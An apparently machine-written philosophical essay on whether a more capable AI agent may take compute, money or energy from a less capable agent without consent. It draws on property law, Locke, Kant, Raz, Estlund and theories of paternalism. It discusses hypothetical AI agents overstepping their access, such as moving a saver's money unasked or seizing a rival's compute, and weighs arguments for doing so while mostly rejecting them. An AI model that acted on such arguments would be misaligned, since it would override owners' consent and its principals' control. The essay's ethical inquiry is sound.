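# Whether a more capable AI agent may reallocate another agent's resources without its consent

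## The question, its terms and four test cases

Taking without consent means moving resources out of another agent's control without that agent's agreement. Whether a more capable AI agent may do this to a less capable one is a question for ethics, law and game theory, and it is becoming more practical as people give AI agents logins, wallets and cloud budgets. Usually, the more capable agent believes it could make better use of the other's compute, money or energy. The less capable agent may be a person or another AI.

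An agent is anything that pursues ends by choosing actions, including people, firms, and AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Its resources are whatever it controls and can use for its ends, such as processor time, money, stored energy, data, or land. An agent need not own what it controls. A thief controls the car he is driving, and a trustee controls money that belongs to a child. The definition doesn't require ownership because that would settle many disputes by definition rather than by argument.

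"Taking" is neutral in the same way. Calling an act a taking leaves open whether it was wrong, what the motive was, and whether the taker paid. A burglar takes without consent, and so does a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin in a blizzard and leaves money for the owner.

### Knowing better, using better, being able to take

One agent is more capable than another if it predicts, plans or acts better on the matter in question. A model that forecasts bond prices well may be poor at estimating how much risk a particular saver can tolerate, in which case its skill with bonds doesn't make it the more capable agent for managing her savings.

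People often confuse greater capability with knowing better, using resources better and being able to take them, partly because stories about very advanced AI give one system every advantage. Knowing better means having more accurate beliefs about what will happen to a resource under different plans. Using a resource better means getting more out of it, which raises the question of what there is more of and who benefits. A data-centre operator with good scheduling software can get more computation from the same chips without knowing what the computation is for. Being able to take a resource requires neither knowing better nor using it better. It depends on access, such as a password, administrator rights or control of a robot arm. A crude script with a stolen password can empty a brilliant investor's account. Even an excellent forecaster can only give advice if it has no login.

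These properties also support different conclusions. An agent that knows better has a reason to speak up, and the other has some reason to listen. An agent that can use a thing better has a reason to make an offer, since it can often pay more than the thing is worth to its present holder. It can't always do so, because the benefits may go to people who don't pay for them. Medical research, for example, may be worth a great deal to patients who pay the researcher nothing. Greater power to take a thing gives no reason to take it, and only makes the question of whether the agent may do so matter in practice.

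The more capable agent acts on its belief that it is more capable. That belief may be false, and the less capable agent often can't easily check it.

### Consent and the right to refuse

Consent is an agent's informed and uncoerced agreement, given before the transfer. These conditions are harder to meet when the parties are unequal. An abler agent can foresee consequences that the other cannot, so it can get agreement by leaving something out, and agreement obtained that way is not consent. Approval after the transfer is not consent either. An owner who is pleased to find her money moved has forgiven the taking or adopted it as her own, but she did not agree to it. An owner can, however, consent well in advance and in general terms. If she signs a mandate that lets an agent rebalance her savings as it sees fit, she has consented to the trades within it, including some she would have disliked.

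An agent has the right to refuse if it is entitled to block a transfer of its resources by saying no, without having to justify the refusal. The freedom from justification is the more important part of this definition. If the holder had to give a good reason, the more capable agent would tend to win the argument because it argues better, and the right would protect only holders who could out-argue the taker.

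Private property lets individuals decide how to use scarce things without regard to other people's greater need, and public force backs their decisions. *Property and Ownership* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, revised January 2026) gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and may close it in her own interest even if her workers and the town suffer badly. If the workers occupy the plant to keep it running, she can call the police. Because the right is this strong, the entry argues, it continually needs public justification. Anyone who objects to a more capable agent reallocating another agent's resources must therefore explain why the other agent's ownership should be respected.

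### What a taking infringes

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the complete form of property right, "full liberal ownership", as a package of rights to use a thing, exclude others from it and sell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes slightly finer distinctions, using terms from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld. The owner has a liberty to use the thing, meaning she has no duty to leave it alone, and a claim-right to exclusive possession, meaning everyone else does have that duty. She also has powers to change these rights and duties by licensing someone to do what would otherwise be trespass or by transferring the whole title. For a rented block of processors, use is running jobs on it, exclusion is keeping other people's jobs off it, licensing is lending a colleague a login, and transfer is selling the remaining hours, if the rental contract allows that.

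Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunities, which protect a holder from having her rights changed by someone else's decision. This distinguishes two kinds of taking that look alike from outside. An agent that runs its jobs on someone's processors overnight breaches the owner's right to exclude others but doesn't change who owns the processors. An agent that uses administrator rights to reassign the machines to itself in the register makes the much larger claim that it has the power to decide who owns what.

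Philosophers disagree about which ownership right is central. Many say it is the right to exclude others, but Katz and Dagan, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for a thing. If exclusion is central, borrowing idle processors infringes the right in full, but if agenda-setting is central, a borrower who disturbs none of the owner's plans infringes it less. Either way, ownership is not absolute. Zoning rules limit what owners may build, and some countries let walkers cross private land.

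A pro tanto wrong counts against an act but can be outweighed. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but the promise still counted, so she owes her friend at least an explanation. Consent works differently. An invited guest's entry is not a trespass that needs justifying, because the owner has used her power to permit it.

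The view that taking without consent is a pro tanto wrong is fairly moderate. Someone who accepts this view may approve of a particular taking, but must explain what outweighed the wrong and what the resource's holder is due. A stricter view is that no benefit ever justifies taking without consent, while a more permissive one is that if the outcome is better, there was no wrong to outweigh. Lawyers draw a related distinction between a property rule, under which a resource moves only at a price its holder accepts, and a liability rule, under which a taker may proceed without the holder's consent and pay an objectively set price.

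### Three ways an AI agent can hold resources

When an AI agent loses a resource, its own consent may be the wrong thing to look for, depending on how it came to control that resource.

The simplest arrangement is a budget. A principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, assigns it some compute or money and can recall them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, predicts that principals will want such limits because they will find they can trust agents only so far with bank accounts and digital wallets. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) considers what someone could leave in an AI companion's care and suggests that "bounded expense delegation", along with continuity of contracts, may be the most that current law can reasonably offer. With a budget, the consent that matters is the principal's, so the principal can recall the money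 without the agent's permission. A third party that takes the money is taking it from the principal, and the agent's agreement does not make that acceptable unless the principal had authorised the agent to give money away.

An agent may instead hold resources in trust. Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, describes this as administering money or property for a human owner with a fiduciary responsibility, meaning a duty to act for the owner. On his account, the agent must manage the property in a way the owner would approve of or in the owner's best interests, and within legal and moral limits that protect everyone else. An owner may disapprove of what is best for her, so the agent has to know which standard governs. Under either standard, only the owner can consent to a transfer outside the terms of the trust, though the agent can and should refuse one on her behalf.

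It is doubtful that present AI agents can carry out such duties. *AI Agents are not ready* argues from American agency law that they cannot fulfil the four fiduciary duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the usual means of enforcement also fail because liability does not deter AI agents. If that is right, "in trust" is a standard for judging an AI agent's conduct, but it gives the owner little assurance that the agent will meet it. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* adds that the distinction between managing another's property and having one's own can quickly disappear in practice.

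The remaining possibility is that an AI agent has resources of its own, which it may use for its own purposes and which nobody else has the right to take back. The agent's own consent is at issue only in this case.

Dearnaley thinks that societies should not allow this, at least at first. He imagines someone tipping a coffee-fetching robot that wants only the good of humanity. The robot knows that it understands human values imperfectly, so it probably gives the tip to a charity run by the most capable and best-informed AI systems, which spend it on whatever they expect to do the most good. If AI agents generally behave this way, paying one amounts to paying a voluntary tax to a parallel world government. Dearnaley allows that people might one day want such a government, but thinks they should first be very sure of the systems' alignment and judgement. He also doubts that a ban would work,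 because anyone can found a company or a non-profit and tell its AI staff to do good as they see fit. He has no solution to that problem.

Every payment in the robot story is voluntary, so the argument about accumulation counts against AI agents owning things but doesn't address whether they may take things. It also depends on the robot having no projects of its own. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead assume AI systems that are at least as smart as people and have goals that conflict with human ones. They argue that the law should let such systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, because an agent that expects profitable trade has more to lose from a fight.

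### What the law says today

The law does not currently recognise AI agents as owners. Salib and Goldstein observe that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them. An owner needs legal personhood, the capacity to bear rights and duties, but does not have to be human, since corporations also own property. AI systems lack legal personhood under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

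Several American states have moved to deny AI legal personhood. That commentary counts bills in 12 states since 2022 and enacted bans in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah's text, in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), forbids courts and legislative bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Its definition of personhood includes the rights of non-individual persons, so the ban also covers the kind of personhood corporations have. In Tennessee, the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025) records a measure, law since April 2026, that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. An Ohio bill would prohibit AI systems from owning property, according to Strohacker's (2025) summary of the bill as introduced, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

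The bans change little immediately, because AI systems had no such rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that the bans' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. The bans also leave open whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that existing rules require legal persons to oversee a corporation's management, so an AI agent could not set one up alone.

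English law reaches the same conclusion without a statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that an AI system has no legal personhood and so cannot itself be liable for harm, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports. Scots law distinguishes control of a digital asset from ownership. Under the Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes, control creates a presumption of ownership that evidence can rebut, so gaining control of another's tokens does not by itself make someone their owner.

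Legally, anyone who takes compute from an AI agent today takes it from a person or a company. The exception would be a system with no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and could outlive its creator. Such a system would control resources that it did not legally own. The paper suggests a limited personhood for such systems, modeled on maritime law, which lets claimants sue a ship.

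### Four cases

In the sub-agent case, an orchestrating agent has split a large task among several sub-agents. It decides that one of them is making no progress, ends its run and takes back its compute. If the orchestrator assigned that compute as a budget on behalf of a principal they both serve, this is a recall, and the principal has very likely authorised it already. The case becomes hard if the sub-agent works for somebody else, or if it some day has compute of its own. Losing compute also differs from losing money, because a person without money can still act but a sub-agent without compute cannot.

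In the savings case, a person's money is in a poor investment, and an AI agent with access to the account moves it to a better one without asking her. The agent gains nothing and means only to benefit her. Even if it is right about the investment, she may have had reasons to stay put that a forecast of returns does not capture, such as loyalty to a family firm or a dislike of being managed. If she had authorized the trade, it would not be a taking.

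In the laboratory case, an agent takes a rival's compute and uses it for medical research. The agent estimates that the rival was using the compute for something less valuable. The rival bears the loss, while the benefit would go to many distant patients, who are not yet certain to be helped. The rival may be a human laboratory or an AI agent that holds the compute in trust for one. In both versions, the people behind the rival have not agreed.

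In the emergency case, one patient's ventilator is about to lose power, and an agent drains a passing delivery robot's battery to keep the ventilator running. The robot's charge is part of a company's budget, so the missing consent is the company's. The company loses a little electricity and delivers a parcel late. The agent's superior knowledge matters little here, since anyone can see what the charge is worth to the patient. A good deal depends on whether the agent had time to ask. If it asks and the company says no, it must decide whether to override a refusal, rather than whether to act without an answer.

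## Whether greater ability gives authority over another's resources

An agent that is better than another at deciding what to do with money or compute may think its ability settles who should decide. The reasoning differs with the kind of ability. If the abler agent judges better, it goes like this:

1. The abler agent makes better decisions about the owner's resources than the owner does.
2. Whoever makes better decisions about a resource has the authority to decide what happens to it.
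3. So the abler agent may decide what happens to the owner's resources, even if she refuses.

If the abler agent uses things better, it goes like this:

1. The abler agent would get more out of the resource than its holder does.
2. Whoever would get the most out of a resource may have it.
3. So the abler agent may take the resource without the holder's consent.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise. An agent may be wrong about its own ability, but a sufficiently advanced one might be right. A general answer therefore has to address the moral premises that better judgement gives an agent authority and that making better use of resources gives it ownership of them.

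### Better use, and land said to lie waste

The best-known defence of something close to the better-use premise is John Locke's account, in *Second Treatise* (1689), of how people first come to own things. Locke supposes that God gave the earth to everyone in common. Each person owns her own labour, so when she gathers acorns or tills a field, she joins her labour to something nobody owned, and that thing becomes her property. She doesn't need the other commoners' consent, because people would starve while they waited for it. She must leave "enough, and as good" for others and take no more than she can use before it spoils.

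Locke ties this to productivity. He writes that God gave the world to "the Industrious and Rational". He estimates that an enclosed acre yields at least ten times as much as an equally rich acre of common land, and thinks the true ratio is nearer a hundred. He argues that even at ten to one, someone who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones in effect gives ninety acres to mankind.

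The argument so far applies only to unowned things. Locke says that a newcomer who has equally good land available ought not to meddle with what another's labour has already improved, so a better farmer may not take a worse farmer's field. He had good reason to limit the argument this way, because if better use gave ownership, a settler would lose his field to any more skilful farmer who came along, and an AI agent would likewise lose what it had taken to a more capable one.

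Locke's account of waste extended the argument to land where people were already living. He writes that if the grass inside a fence rots, the land is waste despite the fence and "might be the Possession of any other". He adds that large tracts of land still lie in common because their inhabitants, who have not joined in the use of money, have more than they can use. On this view, a Native American hunter owns the deer he kills but not the ground he hunts over. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel concluded in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that peoples who live by hunting over more land than they need cannot complain if more industrious nations take part of it. Defenders of colonial settlement used such reasoning to justify taking land without the inhabitants' consent.

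Locke doesn't apply the standard evenly. English commons also go uncultivated, yet he says nobody may enclose one without the other commoners' consent, because they hold it in common by agreement. He also allows a rich man to hoard gold, because gold doesn't rot and so isn't wasted, and because people tacitly agreed to unequal holdings by accepting money. His argument therefore protects idle wealth in England but lets settlers take lightly used land in America. The difference depends on whose arrangements he counts as an agreement and has little to do with how productively people use land or wealth.

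An agent could easily make the same mistake with compute. If it finds a company's processors running at a fifth of capacity, it may class the unused capacity as waste when the company is keeping it for a surge in demand.

### Kant on taking land for a people's improvement

Immanuel Kant's *Science of Right* (1797), also known as the *Doctrine of Right*, denies that owning land depends on using it. According to Section 15, a person need not cultivate land to acquire it, because cultivation is only an outward sign of taking possession, and other signs take less effort. Someone who works land that already belongs to another loses the labour. Neighbouring peoples may hunt, herd or farm within their own boundaries as they please, and each may resist an attempt to impose a different use. An owner who uses her land unproductively is therefore still exercising her right to it.

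Kant then asks whether a people may use its superiority to found colonies by force or deceptive purchase, disregarding the inhabitants' prior possession. He considers the excuse that this would bring the inhabitants under law and fill nearly empty continents, and dismisses it as letting a good end justify any means. In section 62 he allows settlement at a distance, where neither group interferes with the other. Where herders or hunters depend on large areas of land, settlers may come only by a contract that does not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance about what they are giving up. The rule against exploiting ignorance matters a great deal between unequal agents, because a more capable buyer can get through a clever bargain what it would otherwise have had to seize.

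Kant's reason is that one party's will cannot impose on others an obligation they would not otherwise have. Only a will that includes everyone's, expressed in common laws, can settle conclusively who owns what. A superior people's decision cannot do this, however well informed it is, because it is still the decision of one party.

Kant says that a person may take possession of as much land as he can defend. This rule concerns the first acquisition of land that nobody holds, and Kant treats all acquisition before there are common laws as provisional. He doesn't extend the rule to seizing what someone already has, so it doesn't support a much abler agent in taking a weaker agent's compute, even though few weaker agents could defend theirs.

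Kant had not always thought this way. *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism* (Kleingeld, 2014) shows that he said in lectures, probably from 1782, that India would be happier under a European sovereign, and claimed in notes from the 1780s that Africans and Native Americans could not govern themselves. The naturalist Georg Forster criticised such rankings of the races, and Kant defended his in print in 1788. According to Kleingeld, Kant began to treat the consent of non-Europeans as a constraint on Europeans only when he gave up the ranking in the mid-1790s. His error is a reason to distrust a stronger party's estimate of a weaker party's abilities, but it does not rule out reallocation by an agent whose estimate is correct.

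### Better judgement, from Mill to Raz

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, but he excluded from this protection children, people who still need others to look after them, and what he called "backward states of society". He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern such societies if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Mill had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, so he had first-hand experience of this kind of government.

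Mill thought that anyone capable of improving through free and equal discussion should be free of compulsion, even by wiser people. His exclusions from this rule are troubling mainly because he judged whole societies to lack that capacity and let their rulers act on that judgment.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives an account much closer to the better-judgement premise in *The Problem of Authority*. He asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers with the "service conception", on which authorities serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Under his normal justification thesis, agent A has authority over agent B if B would conform better to the reasons that already apply to B by following A's directives than by acting on those reasons directly. A's directives should also be based on those reasons. Raz's independence condition adds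 that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself.

Drug doses fit these conditions well. A patient has her own reasons to avoid a stroke, a pharmacist knows better than she does how much blood thinner that takes, and it matters little whether she works out the dose herself. When the conditions hold, the directive is more than advice to weigh with her other reasons. Raz, quoted by Himma in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, writes that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

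A very able AI agent could probably meet Raz's normal justification thesis for many people on many matters, but that would not give it enough authority to take their resources. The reasons that count are the owner's own, so the good her money could do for the agent or for strangers counts only so far as she already had reason to pursue it. The authority is also limited. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses Raz's conditions in connection with generative AI and the law, points out that authority always holds over particular subjects and within a particular scope. An agent could have authority over one person's drug doses but not over her savings or her neighbour's drug doses.

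Authority to direct someone is also different from a right to act on her property. If Raz's conditions hold, the owner has a duty to follow the agent's directive to move her money. But an agent that moves the money itself has not directed her to do anything, and her duty to comply with a directive would not show that the agent may act in her place. A patient may be obliged to take the tablets her pharmacist prescribes, but the pharmacist still may not slip them into her food. States also claim a right to enforce their directives, but they need an additional justification for it.

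### Expertise and the right to rule

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that greater ability, even when real, does not by itself give someone authority over others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that this knowledge obliges everyone else to submit. He argues that a justification for rule has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

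*The Death of the Legal Author* distinguishes epistemic authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A surgeon's knowledge gives a patient good reason to believe that an operation would help, but the surgeon still needs the patient's consent to operate.

Estlund's appeal to disagreement may weaken as the gap in ability grows. Nobody now disputes that chess programs play better than people, and one day nobody may dispute that some AI system forecasts markets better. But people would still disagree about what is worth having, which forecasting doesn't settle. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes a similar argument about the moral constraints that developers build into AI systems. If we were certain what the reasons favoured overall, we would be justified in acting on it. Since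 we aren't, nobody can safely legitimise exercising authority by appealing to the right answer, and the paper considers giving everyone affected a say instead. The argument wouldn't apply to an agent that knew the moral truth and could demonstrate it to others, but an agent can be good at prediction without being able to do either.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Raz and Estlund to an imagined superintelligent system with a limited mandate to govern. He starts from a much simpler tool, COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Rost thinks judges could keep the program in an advisory role because they could still judge the cases themselves.

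Rost reads Raz's account as working only where people can check an authority's record against what would have happened without it. People can roughly do this for a central bank. A far more capable system would change the conditions people need to make that comparison, and it could foresee and shape the measures they use to judge it. People would need abilities they lack to tell whether those measures still captured what mattered.

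Rost gives a conceptual analysis of one hypothetical system, so it provides little evidence of how often people could check an agent that only picks investments. Still, if he is right, a wider gap in ability makes the more capable agent more likely to meet Raz's test, but also makes it harder for anyone else to confirm that it does.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems cannot have authority, however capable they are, because exercising authority requires moral responsibility, which they arguably lack. Their orders would then create no obligation, just as a small child's orders create none for her older siblings. The premise that authority requires moral responsibility is contestable, and even if it is true, a person or a firm could still claim authority and exercise it through an AI agent.

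### Wikler's argument

Most people accept that some adults may decide for others. Courts appoint guardians for people with dementia or severe intellectual disability, and guardians control their wards' money. In his 1979 article "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded", the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what justifies such powers over people with mild intellectual disability. The title uses the term current at the time.

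The usual justification for restricting people with a mild intellectual disability is that they foresee consequences less well than others, so they are more likely to harm themselves by signing a bad contract or mishandling money. But gifted people foresee consequences better than average adults do. If greater ability entitles average adults to overrule people with a mild disability, it also entitles gifted people to overrule average adults. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either give up the restrictions or find a relevant difference between the two cases.

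Wikler considers the idea that competence is a threshold. Some tasks take a certain amount of ability, and having more makes little difference. A person who can read a bus timetable will catch the right bus about as reliably as a professor of linguistics. If managing one's own life is a task of this kind, normal adults have enough ability for it, and the extra ability of gifted people gives them no claim over anyone.

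How much ability is enough depends on how hard life is, which people partly determine through the institutions they build. Making contracts simpler and easier to cancel, for example, would let some people manage who now cannot, and making them more complicated would have the opposite effect. A mildly impaired person's incompetence is therefore partly the result of other people's choices, so whether to restrict her is partly a question of justice. One has to weigh the burden that simpler arrangements would place on everyone else against her loss of liberty.

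Wikler applied this to cognitive enhancement in a 2009 chapter that Hanson (2009) quotes at length in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild disabilities often do not seem dull to themselves on certain farms but do after moving to the city. As the abler majority arranges society to suit itself, the others become incompetent, and humane governments take away some of their rights to protect them. He then asks whether, if only some people received cognitive enhancement, they would be entitled to take away the rights of the rest with humanitarian intent. "In a word: yes," he answers. He denies that anyone has an inalienable right to self-determination that would rule out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. Normal adults could thus fall below the threshold of competence without losing any ability.

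Hanson uses this to challenge paternalists, asking whether people who think their superior minds justify ruling others would accept the same treatment from enhanced successors. The challenge tests their consistency, but it doesn't refute Wikler, who wonders whether we object only because we would be the ones overruled. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) gives a classical liberal reply. It accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, and it defends an argument for protecting cognitive "normals" from the enhanced. But if that protection depends on competence, it fails in the situation Wikler describes, where normal adults can no longer cope.

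Even if Wikler is right, his argument doesn't permit much taking, because it supports guardianship, and a guardian holds the ward's money for the ward's benefit. If an agent correctly judged an owner incompetent, the argument would give it a reason to want someone to manage her money for her, but not a reason to spend the money on medical research.

### Whether an abler agent could raise the threshold

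A threshold protects less able agents only if it has a basis other than the convenience of the people who set it. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* observes that capacities vary continuously across a population and over a person's life. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Autonomy and Enhancement*, find that many mainstream accounts of autonomy give a role to reasoning ability, and conclude that improving people's reasoning would increase their autonomy. If autonomy keeps rising with ability, it is odd that the right to decide for oneself should stop rising at a level most adults happen to reach.

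Some arbitrariness is harmless. People don't suddenly mature on their eighteenth birthday, but the law needs a voting age, and several ages would be reasonable. The serious question is whether anything determines even a rough range for the cutoff.

Better results alone do not give an agent authority over another's resources. Extra ability soon stops helping with a bus timetable, so there is a natural point at which someone has enough. Investing may have no such point. Suppose that ordinary savers earn 3% a year, professionals 5% and an AI agent 9%. These figures do not establish a sufficient level of skill, and a threshold based on results would rise whenever a better investor came along.

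A more stable basis is someone's ability to make her own decisions. She has to understand the choice and its main consequences, weigh them against what she cares about, and settle on an answer. She doesn't become worse at this when a better forecaster arrives. John Rawls describes human equality in a similar way in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he compares it to being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre, but all of them are equally inside.

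A far more capable agent might object that humans understand consequences as poorly by its standards as children do by ours. (It might also claim a higher moral status, but that is a different argument.) The objection is right about some choices. If a financial product is too intricate for anyone to follow unaided, people fail the test of understanding even by the existing standard, but only for that product, not for their lives as a whole.

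Competence of this kind depends on the task, so the exact position of any one line matters less. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. Bromwich and Millum (2026) likewise argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that the decisions of people with marginal autonomy deserve a kind of respect compatible with protecting them from harm.

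An abler agent could still try to raise the threshold for competence, either by announcing a higher standard or by making the world harder to live in. If it only announces a higher standard, people manage their affairs as well as before, and the agent has relabelled its own superiority as their incompetence. If it makes the world harder, their incompetence is real, but the agent gains power from a difficulty it created. If a landlord fitted doors too heavy for her tenants to open, their being unable to get out would not entitle her to take over their errands. She should first fix the doors or help the tenants open them. Likewise, the agent seems to owe people a simpler option or help using the new one.

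It is less clear how much a society owes people who struggle with its complexity, because simpler options can be expensive and no society is simple enough for everyone. People who accept confusing tax forms and phone contracts that disadvantage neighbours with mild disabilities would have less reason to complain if more capable agents later disadvantaged them in the same way.

Locke writes that people are partial in their own cases where there is no known and impartial judge. This is a reason not to let the abler agent set the standard of competence itself. A legislature can reasonably raise the standard for a particular task, as when it requires a prescription for antibiotics. But an agent that would gain control of someone's money by finding her incompetent has a stake in the finding, even if the finding is correct.

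The threshold need not exclude AI agents. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues, in Rawls's terms, that AI systems could have the capacity to form judgements and restrain their conduct in light of moral norms. It reports that current systems reason about new moral cases more consistently across different framings than typical human subjects do, though this may not yet amount to the full capacity. If this kind of capacity is what matters, an AI agent with its own resources could also pass the threshold, and a more capable AI agent would then have no more authority over it than over a competent person.

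### The savings case

Suppose the agent in the savings case, which moves a person's money without asking her, is right that the new investment will earn more.

A more capable agent doesn't gain authority over another's resources because it would use them better. Locke thinks that people may lose what they waste, but even he holds that money doesn't spoil and that its owner may keep more than she uses. Earning a poor return on money isn't waste in his sense. Kant holds that an owner may decide how to use what is hers.

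Better judgement gives the agent a stronger claim to authority. If the owner wants only the highest return for a given risk, and the agent has a good enough record that she can check, then on Raz's account she may have a duty to follow its instruction to sell. But that duty would be hers to carry out, and she could not do so if the agent never instructed her. If she keeps the money where it is out of loyalty to a family firm, any directive would have to take that loyalty into account. She may also have good reason to decide for herself whether to go on supporting her relatives, in which case the independence condition is not met and the agent has no authority over the matter.

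The agent also cannot justify its action by claiming that she is incompetent. She understands that one investment is expected to earn more than the other, so she is competent to make this choice, however much better the agent is at forecasting. If she had advanced dementia, someone would have to manage the money for her, but a court would have to appoint that person and would hold them to account.

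The hardest case is one where AI agents have made the market so complicated that she can no longer tell a sound investment from a ruinous one. She then needs protection, such as a plain savings account, independent advice, or a mandate she can revoke. All of these leave the decision with her, and the agent could offer any of them before touching the money. Its ability gives it a good reason to warn her and offer to manage the account, but it would need a different justification to move the money against her wishes, such as the benefit to her.

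## Taking for the owner's own good

Suppose the saver is well above the threshold of competence, and the AI agent moves her money only to make her better off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because one believes this will improve her welfare or in some way promote her interests, values or good. Moving the saver's money fits this definition whether she refused or never heard of the plan, since she didn't consent in either case.

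The word "only" narrows the definition. If the agent's developer earns a commission on each trade, the agent may have a second motive, and the benefit to the owner doesn't justify the commission. Dworkin also rejects the view that a real benefit is enough, because that view ignores how the benefit came about.

### Checking a choice and overriding it

Mill allowed one kind of interference with competent adults. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so the bystander can't explain. A soft paternalist would hold him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. On this view, if he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the bystander must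 let him. A hard paternalist thinks the bystander may sometimes stop him anyway.

Joel Feinberg gave the fullest defence of the soft view in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book about what the criminal law may forbid. He held that the state may prevent someone from harming herself only when her conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. He doubted that this should be called paternalism, since it protects people from harms they haven't really chosen.

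Suppose the agent learns that the saver's fund is a fraud. Her decision to keep paying into it rests on a false belief, so a soft paternalist could let the agent hold back her next payment until it had told her, but not pick a new fund for her. If the fund is merely mediocre and its fees appear on every statement she reads, a soft paternalist has no reason to check whether she understands her choice.

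An agent that forecasts much better than the owner could use soft paternalism to justify many interventions, because it will nearly always know something relevant that she doesn't. If every such gap in her knowledge made her choice non-voluntary, soft paternalism would permit whatever hard paternalism permits. A gap should therefore count only if the missing information would change her decision, and even then the obvious remedy is to tell her.

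The kind of mistake she is making also matters. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also corrects the ends. The saver is wrong about means if she stays in the fund because she thinks it pays best. If she stays because it finances her cousin's firm, the agent could only object to her ends. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a related distinction between judging someone mistaken by a standard internal to her own evaluative outlook and by a wholly external one. The internal standard can include her "true" or "ideal" self, which leaves an interfering agent a good deal of room to decide what she is really like.

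Most of this literature is about what governments may do. Arneson notes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) that Feinberg doesn't seem to take a position on whether paternalistic reasons can count when one private individual decides how to treat another. An AI agent with a login is much closer to a private individual than to a legislature, so Feinberg's conclusions about what governments may and may not do don't automatically apply to it.

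### Conly's defence of coercion

Mill's best-known argument against paternalism is that people usually know their own interests better than anyone who would interfere. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), points out that a utilitarian argument like this can establish only a presumption against interference. That presumption would not hold against an agent that reliably knew the owner's interests better than the owner did. Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, based on the absolute value of free choice, but thinks even that one allows some paternalism.

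Sarah Conly argues against the presumption against paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She cites psychological research showing that people make predictable mistakes about how to get what they want, and argues that the law should sometimes stop them. She would ban cigarettes, limit how much people can borrow and make them save more. Her paternalism is about means, since the smoker she wants to stop would rather live longer. She would allow a coercive rule only if it serves people's own long-term ends, works, does more good than harm, and no less burdensome measure would do as well.

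A milder measure is a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. Employers who enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out get higher savings rates than employers who wait for staff to sign up. Conly thinks nudges leave too many people unprotected. An agent might still nudge the saver by announcing that it will move her money on Friday unless she objects. But opt-out schemes work largely because people tend to do nothing, so her silence would be poor evidence that she agreed. If she never accepted such an arrangement, the agent would still be taking her money without her consent.

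Conly's argument supports compulsory pensions much better than it supports the agent. A pension law is public and voters can repeal it, while the agent's trade is secret until it is done. Telling the owner would also usually be more efficient than overriding her, so the trade tends to fail Conly's last condition. Conly's argument is stronger when the owner's problem isn't a lack of information. Suppose the saver has resolved every January for ten years to leave the fund and has never filled in the form. Moving her money would carry out her own plan. The agent could still ask her for standing permission to make such moves, which she could give with one answer instead of a form. If she never answers that either, a paternalist has a serious argument that the agent should go ahead.

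### Whose judgement governs

Seana Shiffrin's "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000) suggests what would be wrong with taking an agent's resources for its own good, even if the agent benefited. On her view, A acts paternalistically towards B when A substitutes its judgement or agency for B's, over B's interests or matters that are legitimately B's to control, because A regards its own as superior. This is wrong because it fails to respect B as someone capable of running those matters.

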